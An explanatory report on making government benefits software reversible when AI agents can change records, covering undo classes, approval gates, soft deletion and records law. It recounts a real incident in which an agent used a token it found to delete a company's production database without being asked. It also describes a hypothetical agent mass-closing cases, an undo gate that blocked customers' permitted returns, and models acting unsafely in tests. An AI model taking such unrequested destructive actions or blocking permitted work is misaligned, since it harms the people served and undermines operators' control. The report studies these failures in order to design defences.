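# Reversible design for government software operated by AI agents

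## What it means to undo an action in a government system

Reversible design means building software so that people can undo, correct or limit a wrong action. Undoing a change in a word processor is easy because the document is in one place, one person is editing it, and nobody else has acted on the mistake yet. Government records seldom meet those conditions. If a benefits office wrongly closes a case in the evening, by morning it may have sent a letter, stopped a payment and passed the closure on to other offices' computers, and reopening the case doesn't reverse any of those effects.

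The problem is older than AI, but agencies are now starting to hand such work to AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, with limited human direction. In *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, an Urban Institute guide for state and local agencies, Cressman (2026) describes agentic tools that take people through benefits applications and help them act, and warns that errors there directly affect people's lives. An agent that only reads and drafts can do limited damage to a record. The harder case is an agent with write access, which can change benefit, payment or case records itself.

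### From a tool call to the outside world

When an AI agent closes a food assistance case, the model produces a structured request, such as "close this case, reason: income over the limit", and ordinary software runs it under the login the agency has given the agent. Engineers call this a tool call. It changes the system of record, the database the agency treats as the authoritative source for facts such as who is entitled to a benefit. At this point, only one status field has changed, from "active" to "closed", and a worker who knows the old value can restore it.

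Most of the consequences come overnight. Benefit systems rely on batches, which are scheduled programs that process every record meeting some condition as a group, even if the data in a record is wrong. For example, *Non-Interface Batches*, a staff reference from the Kansas Department for Children and Families, lists a daily batch that reruns the eligibility calculation for queued cases and another that collects every pending letter and sends it to a print vendor. A nightly batch issues benefits for the current or previous month, and a monthly one, run four business days before the month ends, issues the next month's.

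Closing a case can also affect other records and programs. When a Kansas child care case closes, a nightly batch puts end dates on the family's care plans and, where applicable, notifies the provider that the plan has ended. When a household's cash assistance stops, a monthly batch queues its food assistance for recalculation. A worker who reopens the original case may still have to find and repair everything the batches changed because of the closure.

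The data then leaves the agency for an outside contractor, which runs the card accounts that Kansas pays food benefits into. According to Kansas DCF's *EBT Guide for Staff* (EBT stands for electronic benefit transfer), the state sends benefit authorizations to the contractor in monthly and daily batches, and the regular monthly benefit is available to the cardholder by 06:00 on the same day each month. The contractor's system also holds its own records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Functional and technical EBT system requirements* (2025) requires a state to make sure that its card system maintains a master issuance file for households and their current authorizations.

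The money moves even later, when the household shops. FRAC (2025), an anti-hunger organization, gives the example of a $50 purchase. The processor deducts $50 from the household's account, pays the store, and then claims the $50 from the state's letter of credit for SNAP, the federal food assistance program that states administer. A mistaken benefit is therefore only a number in a contractor's database until the household spends it on groceries.

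Copies of a record in other systems can also still show a closure after the agency has corrected its own record. Kansas DCF's *Batch Interfaces* describes a daily list of clients that goes to a separate system, which staff use to request Social Security records. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, told states that from July 24, 2025, it would require SNAP data from them or their card processors for a national database (USDA, 2025).

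The agency can therefore restore an old value on its own authority only in its own database. If it has already sent the data to a print vendor, a card contractor or another agency, it has to ask the recipient to correct its copy. Such a request won't help once a household has read the letter or spent the money. Devvret Rishi, an executive at the data security company Rubrik, similarly says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that bank transfers and other actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

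States met this boundary in November 2025, during a federal shutdown and a lawsuit over SNAP funding. USDA (2025) instructed them to load only reduced benefits. It ordered any state that had already sent a full payment file to "immediately undo any steps taken" to issue full benefits, or risk losing federal administrative money. How a state could do this depended on how far the payment had progressed. A state might withdraw a file that the processor had not yet loaded. Once benefits were on cards, the state would have to take them back out of household accounts, or recover the money from households that had already spent it.

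### Restoration, compensation and containment

Engineers distinguish two kinds of undo, restoration and compensation. Restoration returns a record or system exactly to its earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three demanding conditions for it: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition and fail the other two, which matters because agencies often point to their logs when asked how they would recover.

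The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives an illustrative example of an agent that should only draft replies to service requests. During a surge in demand, it starts causing tickets to close, because the ticketing system automatically marks a ticket as resolved after certain replies. Staff restore the tickets' status by reopening them with a step they tested before launch. If a client had already received an incomplete answer and given up, Waghmare and Sufi's condition about outsiders would not be met, and reopening the ticket would be only part of the repair.

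Restoring an exact earlier state can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files that an agent had edited and another writer had later changed. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original contents exactly but erased the later writer's legitimate work. A merge procedure kept both sets of changes when they fell in separate paragraphs and deferred the decision when they overlapped. The test used small text files on a test machine, but the same hazard exists in a benefits office, where loading last night's copy of the database would erase the new address that a family reported this morning.

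When an agency can't restore the earlier state, it can sometimes take a compensating action, which offsets the original action without erasing it. Kansas, for example, runs a daily batch job to find households from which the state has collected too much while recovering an old overpayment. For most of them, the job creates a task for staff to issue a refund. The excess collection stays on the books alongside the refund, and the household has gone without the money in the meantime. Database researchers developed the general idea in the 1980s as the "saga", a long transaction split into steps, each with a compensating step to run if a later one fails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In its account, an agent's own state, its working context, can always be restored to an earlier point, but the world it has acted on can be only partly restored.

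Zhai and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the effort needed to reverse an action is a property of the action, so a more capable model cannot reduce it. However well a model plans, it cannot unsend a delivered email. A better model should make fewer mistakes, which would leave an agency with fewer to reverse, but each remaining mistake would take as much effort to repair as before. By their argument, an agency can reduce that effort only by changing the tools and the workflow, for instance by adding a cancel function or moving the irreversible step to the end.

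Containment limits how much harm an action can do before someone notices and stops it. On October 10, 2025, during the shutdown, federal officials directed states not to send their November SNAP files to their card vendors until further notice. The reason was a lack of funds, not a faulty file, but a designer would want the same mechanism for catching errors, since a file can still be changed before it is sent. Holding files also creates problems. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, wrote that the hold had left states with complex operational questions to resolve, and each day of delay leaves less time before families expect to be paid.

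An interface can blur these differences, because a button labelled *Undo* implies restoration even when the software cannot deliver it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents that operate ordinary applications, calls this a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". Before the user commits to anything, its rollback screen marks the steps that the software cannot compensate for automatically. Researchers have gone on to propose graded classes of reversibility, but an agency first needs to distinguish restoration, compensation and containment.

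### Recovery point and recovery time

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for US federal systems, defines two measures of recovery in its 2010 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*. The recovery point is the moment before a disruption to which an agency can restore its data, so it determines how much recent work the agency loses. If an office copies its database every midnight and the system crashes at 17:00, the office loses seventeen hours of changes. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay down before the effect on other systems and on the agency's work becomes unacceptable. NIST sets it below the maximum tolerable downtime because staff usually need time after the system returns to reprocess what they missed. Shorter recovery times cost more. For example, keeping a live duplicate of a system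 is far more expensive than storing a backup tape.

NIST wrote these definitions with outages in mind, but a system keeps running after an agent takes a wrong action. It continues to accept legitimate changes and copies the wrong data into each new backup. The newest backup may therefore be useless, and the recovery point that matters is the last moment when the affected records were correct. Finding that moment can take longer than restoring the backup.

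### What agents change, and what they do not

Errors in benefits work were common long before agents. SNAP's national payment error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025. Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, points out that this rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments and that most errors are unintentional. The rate does not separate isolated errors from those that affect thousands of cases at once, but mass errors have long had ordinary causes. On the last business day of each month, a Kansas script closes food, cash and child care cases in which a periodic review is due and the record still shows the form as sent and incomplete. If a mailroom backlog left returned forms unlogged, the script would close the cases of families who had done everything required of them. Similarly, a clerk who has misunderstood an income rule will misapply it to every file on the desk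 until a supervisor notices.

Agents make mistakes spread faster and further. An agent works through the night, faster than any clerk, and the Government of Canada gives mass emails and bulk updates as examples of how quickly a small mistake can escalate. Credentials matter as much as speed. A script normally does one job with one login, but much of an agent's usefulness comes from its access to several systems, so its mistakes can do harm in more places. Its errors can also be more uniform. Among a hundred clerks, some will read a rule correctly and others will misread it in different ways, while a single agent can apply the same misreading to every case it handles.

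A single database query will usually find all the cases affected by a script's error. An AI model may answer the same question differently on different days, so an agent's errors can be inconsistent and harder to search for. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical tasks such as updating a database should go to a deterministic script, which can also write an "undo file" recording the original state. Following this advice would make cleanup much easier, but an agent could still give the script the wrong list of cases.

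The usual answer to these problems is to have a person approve each step, but some officials doubt that they can do this. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at USDA, called the practice "untenable" after staffing cuts. Rojas would rather give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still wanted people in the loop. If Rojas is right about the staffing, more mistakes will reach the record, and agencies will depend more on being able to reverse them.

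### The example agency

Published accounts of real incidents rarely include enough figures to work through a recovery, so the example here uses an invented benefits office with round numbers.

The office pays 400,000 households about $300 a month each, a total of $120 million. At 18:00 one evening, an AI agent that has misread an income rule starts closing 20 cases a minute. Staff notice fifteen hours later, at 09:00, when it has closed 18,000 cases, or 4.5 percent of the caseload. The payment file goes to the card contractor at noon.

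If all 18,000 households are entitled to their benefits, the noon file will be $5.4 million short. If a worker needs five minutes to check and reopen a case, reopening them all will take 1,500 hours of work, or 500 people for the three hours available. Restoring the midnight backup would not solve the problem, because it already contains 7,200 of the wrong closures. A backup made just before 18:00 is clean, but loading it whole would erase every legitimate change that staff, clients and overnight batches have made since. If rebuilding the payment file takes an hour, the corrections must be finished by 11:00. The office could hold the file past noon, but that would risk late payments to the 382,000 households whose cases the agent never touched. Closure letters may already be with the printer. If someone had noticed after one hour, the agent would have closed only 1,200 cases, which a large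 office might have reopened by hand.

What happens that morning depends almost entirely on decisions the office made, or failed to make, long before the agent started. What would it take to require government bodies to build systems that let staff correct those 18,000 cases by noon? And which actions would still be hard to reverse, however well the office had built its system?

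## Sorting an agency's actions by how far they can be undone

Before an office can make its agent's actions reversible, it needs a list of them. The list should contain every tool call the agent's login allows, including calls nobody expects the agent to make. If an office bought an agent only to check incomes, but the agent's login can also close cases, closing a case belongs on the list.

For each call, someone who knows the system then checks Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration: the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An address edit meets the first condition if the system keeps every past address, and the second if the agent can edit addresses. It may fail the third, because a stranger may have opened a letter sent to the wrong address. A licence revocation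 may fail both the second and the third. The log may hold the earlier state, but perhaps only a hearing officer can reinstate the licence, and an employer may already have checked the public register.

The results apply to one actor in one system. A supervisor may be able to restore something the agent can't, and an entry can become wrong when a vendor updates a tool or an administrator changes a login. If nobody knows whether a condition holds, the office should assume it doesn't.

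### Five classes and a worst-case default

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested freedom |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
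| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

An agent can take an R4 action only if a person authorizes it. If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. Zhai and colleagues use only four classes and have no equivalent of R3. Government work needs R3 because remedies such as reinstatement or a corrected record often exist but depend on someone the agent doesn't control.

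A tool's name is rarely enough to determine the class, because the same database tool can read one row or delete a whole table, depending on the agent's command. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect and add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. A benefits office might write a rule that updating the phone number of a single case is R1, while every other use of the update tool stays at R4. Such a rule should describe a narrow form known to be safe. Checking that a command lacks dangerous words is not enough, because even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading, can call a function that changes data.

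Any call that the software doesn't recognize gets R4. This default is safe, but it can produce many unnecessary approval requests. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired destructive tools with 25 popular applications that run agents. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, the application's default settings required no human approval. If applications asked about every tool that its maker had not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4 percent. However, among tools that looked destructive but were harmless, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. An office that adopts the R4 default and never classifies its routine calls will overwhelm its staff with requests.

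An office can also move a call to a lower class by saving the earlier state first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the system must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. A saved copy of a file can't justify a lower class for a payment or a disclosure.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 333 tools R0 (changes nothing) and 115 R4 (the worst class), so more than half of the tools that change anything are R4. They wrote these draft labels with AI assistance. The servers include ones for GitHub and Stripe, but an agency would have to write the entries for its own case system.

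An agency could save work by relying on the toolmakers' own descriptions, but the protocol does not enforce them. It lets toolmakers attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so an application must not trust a server's hints unless there is another reason to trust the server.

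Many tools have no useful hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools and found that only 12.9 percent carried a destructive hint that applied to the tool. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found, in a smaller random sample, that 72 servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so a missing hint reflects the vendor's habits more than the tool's behavior. Even when hints are present, none of the four can show whether a later action could compensate for the tool's effects.

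Waghmare and Sufi could compare the hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. The hints implied a worse class for 85 tools and a better class for 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible carried read-only hints. Some of these differences may be errors in the registry, which nobody has independently verified. For 61 tools, the choice between hints and labels would change whether the agent has to ask.

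The only human review of the labels gives them limited support. Sufi, one of the two coauthors, rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Only 75 of Sufi's ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a worse class. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the middle classes, R1, R2 and R3. Sufi agreed with only one of the registry's 31 "restorable" labels, and in their own recovery experiments the coauthors found a condition missing from one such label. The office should therefore first test any claim that it can restore something exactly.

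Sorting actions also did not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under different policies. In the 1,209 runs that contained no attack, their gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for a cruder rule based only on whether a call reads or writes. The gate did better on attacks, stopping all 29 harmful actions that could be tied to a specific call, while the cruder rule stopped 18. However, all 11 extra catches depended on treating web visits as possible leaks. The runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an office with different tasks might see different numbers, but it can't count on classification alone to save its reviewers time.

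### Calculating a way back

Waghmare and Sufi's labels are written in advance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead have software look for a way back each time an agent proposes a change. A person first writes down how the tools relate to each other, for instance that one tool exactly reverses another, or that a refund compensates for a charge at some loss. Each relation then gives an undo step a score between 0 and 1:

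- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the relation.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is a weight for what the compensation fails to recover.
- An action that uses something up for good or has an effect on an outside party scores 0.

POLAR chains the undo steps and gives the chain the score of its weakest step. It blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or it finds no complete chain. Suppose the author's confidence in a compensating action is 0.9. With a loss of 0.1, the step scores 0.81 and passes, but with a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks the call.

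The conditional relation suits benefits work well, because reopening a case might be a full repair before the overnight batches run but only a partial one afterwards. An auditor can also read the proposed chain of undo steps. However, the version that Kang and colleagues tested doesn't run those steps, so the chain is only an untested plan for recovery.

The test results are mixed. Kang and colleagues ran POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. With one model on the airline tasks, a stripped-down version that blocked nearly every change gained as much as the full system, so the experiment gives no evidence that searching for an undo path helps more than refusing. On the retail tasks, POLAR repeatedly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers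 are entitled to request, and one model's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

An agency must sometimes revoke licences and close cases, so software that blocked every action it couldn't undo would stop lawful work. Classifying actions by how far they can be undone is more useful for deciding who must approve an action and what the system should save beforehand.

### Ten agency actions

The table below sorts the example agency's actions, and a few from other offices, into the five classes. The classes shown are for a system that keeps a full history of each field and lets the agent's login write old values back. Without that history, several rows would move to a worse class.

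| Action | Class | Reason | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case file | R0 | The record stays as it was | None needed |
| Edit an address | R1 | The system keeps the old address and the agent can write it back | Until the office mails something to the new address |
| Deduct an old overpayment from a benefit | R2 | The office can refund the exact sum, but the household goes without it meanwhile | Exact restoration until the payment file leaves at noon |
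| Close a case | R3 | Batches change linked records, and other offices must correct their copies | R1 until the overnight batches run |
| Revoke a licence | R3 | Only an official can reinstate it, and the holder may lose work | Until the holder or the public register receives the change |
| Give a user more access | R3 | The office can withdraw the access but must find out how the user has used it | Until the user next logs in |
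| Delete a file | R4 | Nothing remains to restore | None, unless the system keeps a copy |
| Mail a closure letter | R4 | A correction can follow, but the household has read the first letter | Until the print vendor mails it |
| Publish a name | R4 | Readers may already have copied it | None |
| Send a wire | R4 | The money comes back only if the recipient agrees or a legal process succeeds | Until the bank releases it |

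Some of these classes are debatable. An outside process sometimes recovers a wire, which would suggest R3, but an office can't plan on it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) also lists moving funds as irreversible in its scheme of twelve action classes, but it calls closing a case "semi-reversible". Closing a case is also hard to class because it triggers a letter, and a letter on its own is R4. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notices when they class a change to a record, though they acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A cautious agency could reasonably put closures in R4.

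The time window helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the window ends. In the example agency, staff could have restored a closed case exactly as it was until the overnight batches ran, but they took fifteen hours to notice the closures. The office should therefore class an action by the state it will be in when staff normally find an error, so closing a case is R3 in the table, not R1. If the office found errors within an hour, it could justify R1.

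### Why severity needs its own axis

A reversible action can still do serious harm. A household whose cash benefit stops by mistake may get all the money back a month later, but if it missed the rent in the meantime, the landlord may already have evicted it. The agency's records would show a complete recovery, but its software can't reverse the landlord's decision. Trofimov and Novikov use the term "phantom compensation" for this pattern, in which the original effect is gone but an outsider's reaction to it survives.

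If the closure went in R4 because an eviction is irreversible, nearly every write would end up there too, since almost any change to a benefit could set off something irreversible in a poor household. The classes would then no longer help anyone choose between controls. A single scale also ranks some harmless actions too high. A reminder letter with a typing error hurts nobody, but it is R4 once it arrives, so the scale would rank it above a month of missing benefits that the office later repaid.

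Waghmare and Sufi accept this point, saying that reversibility does not replace an assessment of severity. Canada's federal government has moved toward the same view in the questionnaire it uses to rate automated decision systems. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished impact levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". The Government of Canada's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* treats reversibility and duration as factors alongside the system's context and the risks of its data.

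Researchers who design such schemes for agents also assess reversibility separately from other factors. Hsu and colleagues grade actions mainly by reversibility and record the impact on customers and the number of people affected as separate entries. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) lists reversibility as one of six sources of risk. The others are how harmful the direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on the affected system, and whether anyone can review the action first.

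Tests by Shang and colleagues also suggest that an office shouldn't rely on the agent to judge severity. The researchers gave 20 models situations and had them choose the next action. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, even the leading models acted unsafely in 27 to 40 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3 percent of the cases that a model had handled safely became unsafe.

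The inventory therefore needs a severity rating next to each class. An agency can set it by asking what would happen to the most exposed person if the mistake stood until staff normally found it. A mistaken address edit is trivial for most households, but it could endanger someone hiding from a violent partner if the next letter goes to the old home. The stricter of the two ratings should decide how much freedom the agent gets. If the example agency had considered only whether a worker could reopen a case, it might have classed closures as R1, and the suggested policy would have let the agent close all 18,000 cases and notify staff afterwards. A severity rating that accounted for missed food and rent would have made the agent ask before closing any case.

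## Deleting records so that they can be restored

Deleting a record is irreversible unless the system keeps a copy, which is usually easy to do. With soft deletion, the software marks the record as deleted and hides it, but keeps its contents for a set time. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, makes soft deletion the first defence against data loss, ahead of backups, because application bugs cause most losses.

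### From the marker to the purge

*Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL*, a tutorial from the software consultancy Dashbit, shows how to build soft deletion into an ordinary database. Developers add a column called *deleted_at*, which stays empty for live records. They then write a database rule that intercepts every delete command and puts the current time in that column instead of removing the record. The rule applies even when someone types commands straight into the database. Finally, they create a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) that shows only the rows where the column is empty. The application reads the view, so deleted records disappear from its screens.

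The software restores a record by clearing the column that marks it as deleted. Google's *Soft delete*, a design rule for programming interfaces, defines an Undelete command for this and gives each deleted record a deletion date and a purge date. Lists omit deleted records by default, but a direct request still returns them, so a worker with the case number can find out what happened to the case. When the grace period ends, a scheduled job permanently deletes the row.

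Google's engineers describe delays of 15, 30, 45 or 60 days before permanent deletion as common, and they see little reason to go beyond 60 because users and staff report most problems by then. The coding platform Replit (2025) keeps deleted databases for only seven days, and some services allow only 48 hours. If an agent deletes a record at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before weekday staff return to work.

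Missing records are also harder to notice than wrong ones. A worker may spot an odd income figure, but a deleted case isn't on the screen, and the household may not find out until its next review. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved gradual corruption or deletion that no one noticed until weeks or months after the faulty software was released. An office should set its grace period with such delays in mind.

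### When a deleted record comes back

Large systems keep copies of a record on several machines, and a deletion has to reach all of them. *Tombstones*, part of the manual for Apache Cassandra, a database that stores data this way, gives an example in which three machines each hold the value A. One is offline when the delete command arrives. If the other two only removed A, the next repair, which compares the copies and fills in gaps, would copy A back to them from the third machine. Cassandra's developers call a deleted record that returns this way a zombie.

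To prevent this, Cassandra adds a tombstone, a marker with the time of the deletion. The next repair copies the tombstone to the third machine, and every machine then ignores the older value. Tombstones take up space, so they expire after a grace period, which is ten days by default. If the third machine comes back on day 12, the other two may have cleared both the value and the tombstone, and the deleted record can reappear as a "zombie". To prevent zombies, DataStax's *How is data deleted?* recommends repairing a machine when it recovers, and every table once per grace period.

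The tombstone's grace period keeps deleted records from reappearing by accident, but staff cannot use it to restore a record on purpose. An office that uses such a database therefore still needs a marker column. It should also be careful about shortening the grace period to satisfy a privacy rule, because erased records become more likely to return unless repairs run more often.

### How soft deletion fails

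A view hides deleted records only from the programs that read it. If the program that builds the noon payment file reads the underlying table instead, the office will keep paying households whose cases it has deleted. An agent that writes its own queries could make this mistake in any new query, so its login should have access to the view but not the table. Under Dashbit's method, a rule turns the deletion into an edit, so the database reports that it deleted zero rows, and an agent might conclude that the command failed and look for a stronger one.

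Hidden rows can also block new ones. Suppose the database allows one case per Social Security number, and a household whose case the office has soft-deleted applies again. The old row still holds the number, so it blocks the new case. GitLab's change request *chore(datastore): swap the image name unique index to partial* describes the same fault in a store of software images, where adding an image under a deleted image's name "inserts nothing". The developers' fix is a partial index, which enforces uniqueness only among live rows. For databases that lack partial indexes, CUBA Platform's *Unique Constraints at Database Level* suggests making the name and deletion time unique as a pair. Either fix lets the household apply, but restoring the old case would then produce two live cases with the same number, which someone who knows the household would have to merge. *The hard truth about soft deletion*,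 from thoughtbot, tells developers to plan for this conflict.

Payments, letters and notes all link to a case, and many databases automatically delete linked rows when the main one is deleted. Evil Martians' *Soft deletion with PostgreSQL* warns developers who switch to soft deletion to look for these cascades. If the software marks the case as deleted but permanently deletes its payments, a restored case will have no payment history. *Restricted Deletion* (2019), a design note for the UK government's publishing software, lists the options: the database can block the deletion of a record that others depend on, blank out the link, or delete the dependent records too. Blocking is safest for benefit records, although staff must then deal with the linked rows first. If an office wants to delete a case and its linked rows together, it should give them all the same deletion time, so that a restore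 brings back exactly that group.

Soft deletion does not protect records if the agent can also purge them. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. According to Abdelwahab's post for the hosting company Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a delete command. Users had 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had lost data through the same command on April 13, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the grace period covered only the dashboard. Railway recovered the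 PocketOS data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* in Tom's Hardware.

The grace period therefore has to apply to deletions made by any route, including routes that only programs use. Google's design rule, updated in April 2026, allows an Expunge command that destroys even a live record immediately, but requires a separate permission for it. An agent's login should not have that permission. It also should not be able to change purge dates or switch off the rule that intercepts deletions, which takes one command in Dashbit's design. The purge job needs limits too, and Outschool's *Deleting data without regrets* recommends running it under an account with as few privileges as possible. Google's worst sudden losses came from developers who were new to the code and were working on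 deletion jobs. A coding agent given such a job would be in a similar position. An office can also require a second person to approve each purge.

### What federal law lets an agency purge

A purge that works correctly can still be illegal, because *Disposal of Records (44 U.S.C. Chapter 33)* lets federal agencies destroy records only through its procedures. Usually, an agency proposes a schedule for how long it will keep each kind of record, and the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can approve it after public notice and comment. Agencies must normally keep records of claims by or against the government until the claims are settled, so a benefits office's purge job has to check for unpaid debts and open disputes. State offices follow their own states' records laws.

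According to *How do agencies schedule temporary records?* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an agency must dispose of scheduled records once their retention period expires, with limited exceptions. It must treat records without an approved schedule as permanent. If an office introduces an AI agent that produces a new kind of record, it can't purge those records until an approved schedule covers them.

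Purging a record early is unlawful even when well intended. eCFR's *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (2009) defines unlawful or accidental destruction to include disposing of a record that is unscheduled or permanent, has not reached the end of its retention period, or is subject to a litigation hold or a freedom of information request. The agency must promptly report any such loss to the National Archives. The report must describe the records, the exact circumstances, the safeguards against further loss and, where appropriate, any attempt to recover the records. An office that kept no log of its agent's tool calls would struggle to explain the circumstances. Penalties for unlawful destruction include fines and imprisonment.

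The duty to report can begin before any records are lost. The statute in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)* also requires the head of an agency to report "impending, or threatened" unlawful deletion. If an agent soft-deletes 5,000 files that the schedule protects, and the purge will run in 30 days, the agency arguably must report the deletion even though staff can still restore every file.

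### Which agent materials count as records

On August 21, 2026, Fischer sent agencies new guidance on AI and records (AC 11.2026) in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026). The full text, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether material is a record depends on how the agency uses it, for example whether staff relied on it in a decision or added it to an agency system.

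| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system and either circulated or used for official purposes | Kept only for an employee's convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Never acted on |
| Audit trails | Captured and used for official business, such as an investigation | Left in the AI system and not used for official business |
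| Software | Written by or for the agency, or significantly modified | Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini |

The guidance lists five common uses of AI, in which a person asks a model to research, summarize, draft, transcribe or revise. None involves an agent changing a case record. But under the guidance's factors for deciding what counts as a record, an output that closes a case would almost certainly be one, because the agency has acted on it and stored the result.

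Audit trails are more worrying. Under the guidance, a log of everything employees do in an AI system is not a record just because the agency keeps it, but it becomes one if the agency captures part of it for an investigation. By that reasoning, an agent's log might not be a record until somebody suspects a mistake, and the office could lawfully have deleted it by then. The example agency would need that log to find all 18,000 wrong closures.

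An agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. If an office put an agent's income calculation in this category, it could delete the calculation when the case closed, and with it the best evidence of why the agent closed the case. The statute also requires agencies to document their decisions well enough to protect the rights of the people they affect. It is safer to treat the log of every change an agent makes as a record from the start, and to get a schedule for it.

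### Keeping against erasing

InfoQ (2025) reported a talk in which Netflix engineers said that fear of destroying something important makes teams cautious, but keeping too much exposes the company to legal risk. Government agencies face stricter rules. eCFR's *Implementing Disposition* (2009) lets them keep records past their schedule only in special circumstances, and only if this is consistent with the Privacy Act, which limits records about individuals to what is relevant and necessary for a purpose that the law requires. Courts can also order an agency to keep records past their scheduled date or to destroy them early.

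The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right to erasure, so an organization that receives a valid request must erase the person's data without undue delay. The right has exceptions for legal duties, public tasks and legal claims, so a benefits office can often refuse while it still needs the file. Once no exception applies, hiding the row that holds the person's name and income is not enough, because the data still exists.

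One answer is to restrict access. In Google's design, only administrative tools can reach soft-deleted data, for purposes such as user support and legal discovery. This keeps the file restorable and prevents the agent from accessing it, but an intruder could still steal the data and a court could still demand it.

A short grace period reduces that exposure but leaves less time to catch mistakes. Google Cloud requires the recovery period to fit within its overall deletion deadline. An agency could similarly hide a file 30 days before its retention period ends and purge it when that period is over, so the grace period wouldn't extend how long the agency keeps the file. This works only for planned disposals, because mistaken deletions aren't scheduled in advance.

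The third method is to encrypt each person's file with a separate key and then destroy the key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies in backups that nobody can edit. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) covers this technique for the US government, and NIST (2025) notes that this revision adds guidance on destroying keys and on when an outside party may manage them. An earlier draft, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), defined sanitization as making access infeasible "for a given level of effort", which is weaker than making it impossible. A forgotten copy of the key would undo the erasure, and unencrypted copies in letters, logs or other agencies' databases would remain readable.

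Destroying the key also makes the file impossible to restore, so it belongs in the worst class of the inventory. Waiting 30 days before destroying the key would only move the grace period from the record to the key. Key destruction makes most sense as the last step of a purge, after the grace period and all the legal checks.

### One file from deletion to purge

Suppose the example agency is a federal office, and the retention period for one household's closed case file ends on March 31. The dates below show what happens to the file through a lawsuit.

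| Date | What happens | State of the file |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The software marks the file deleted and sets the purge for April 1 | Hidden from the agent and caseworkers, but records staff can restore it |
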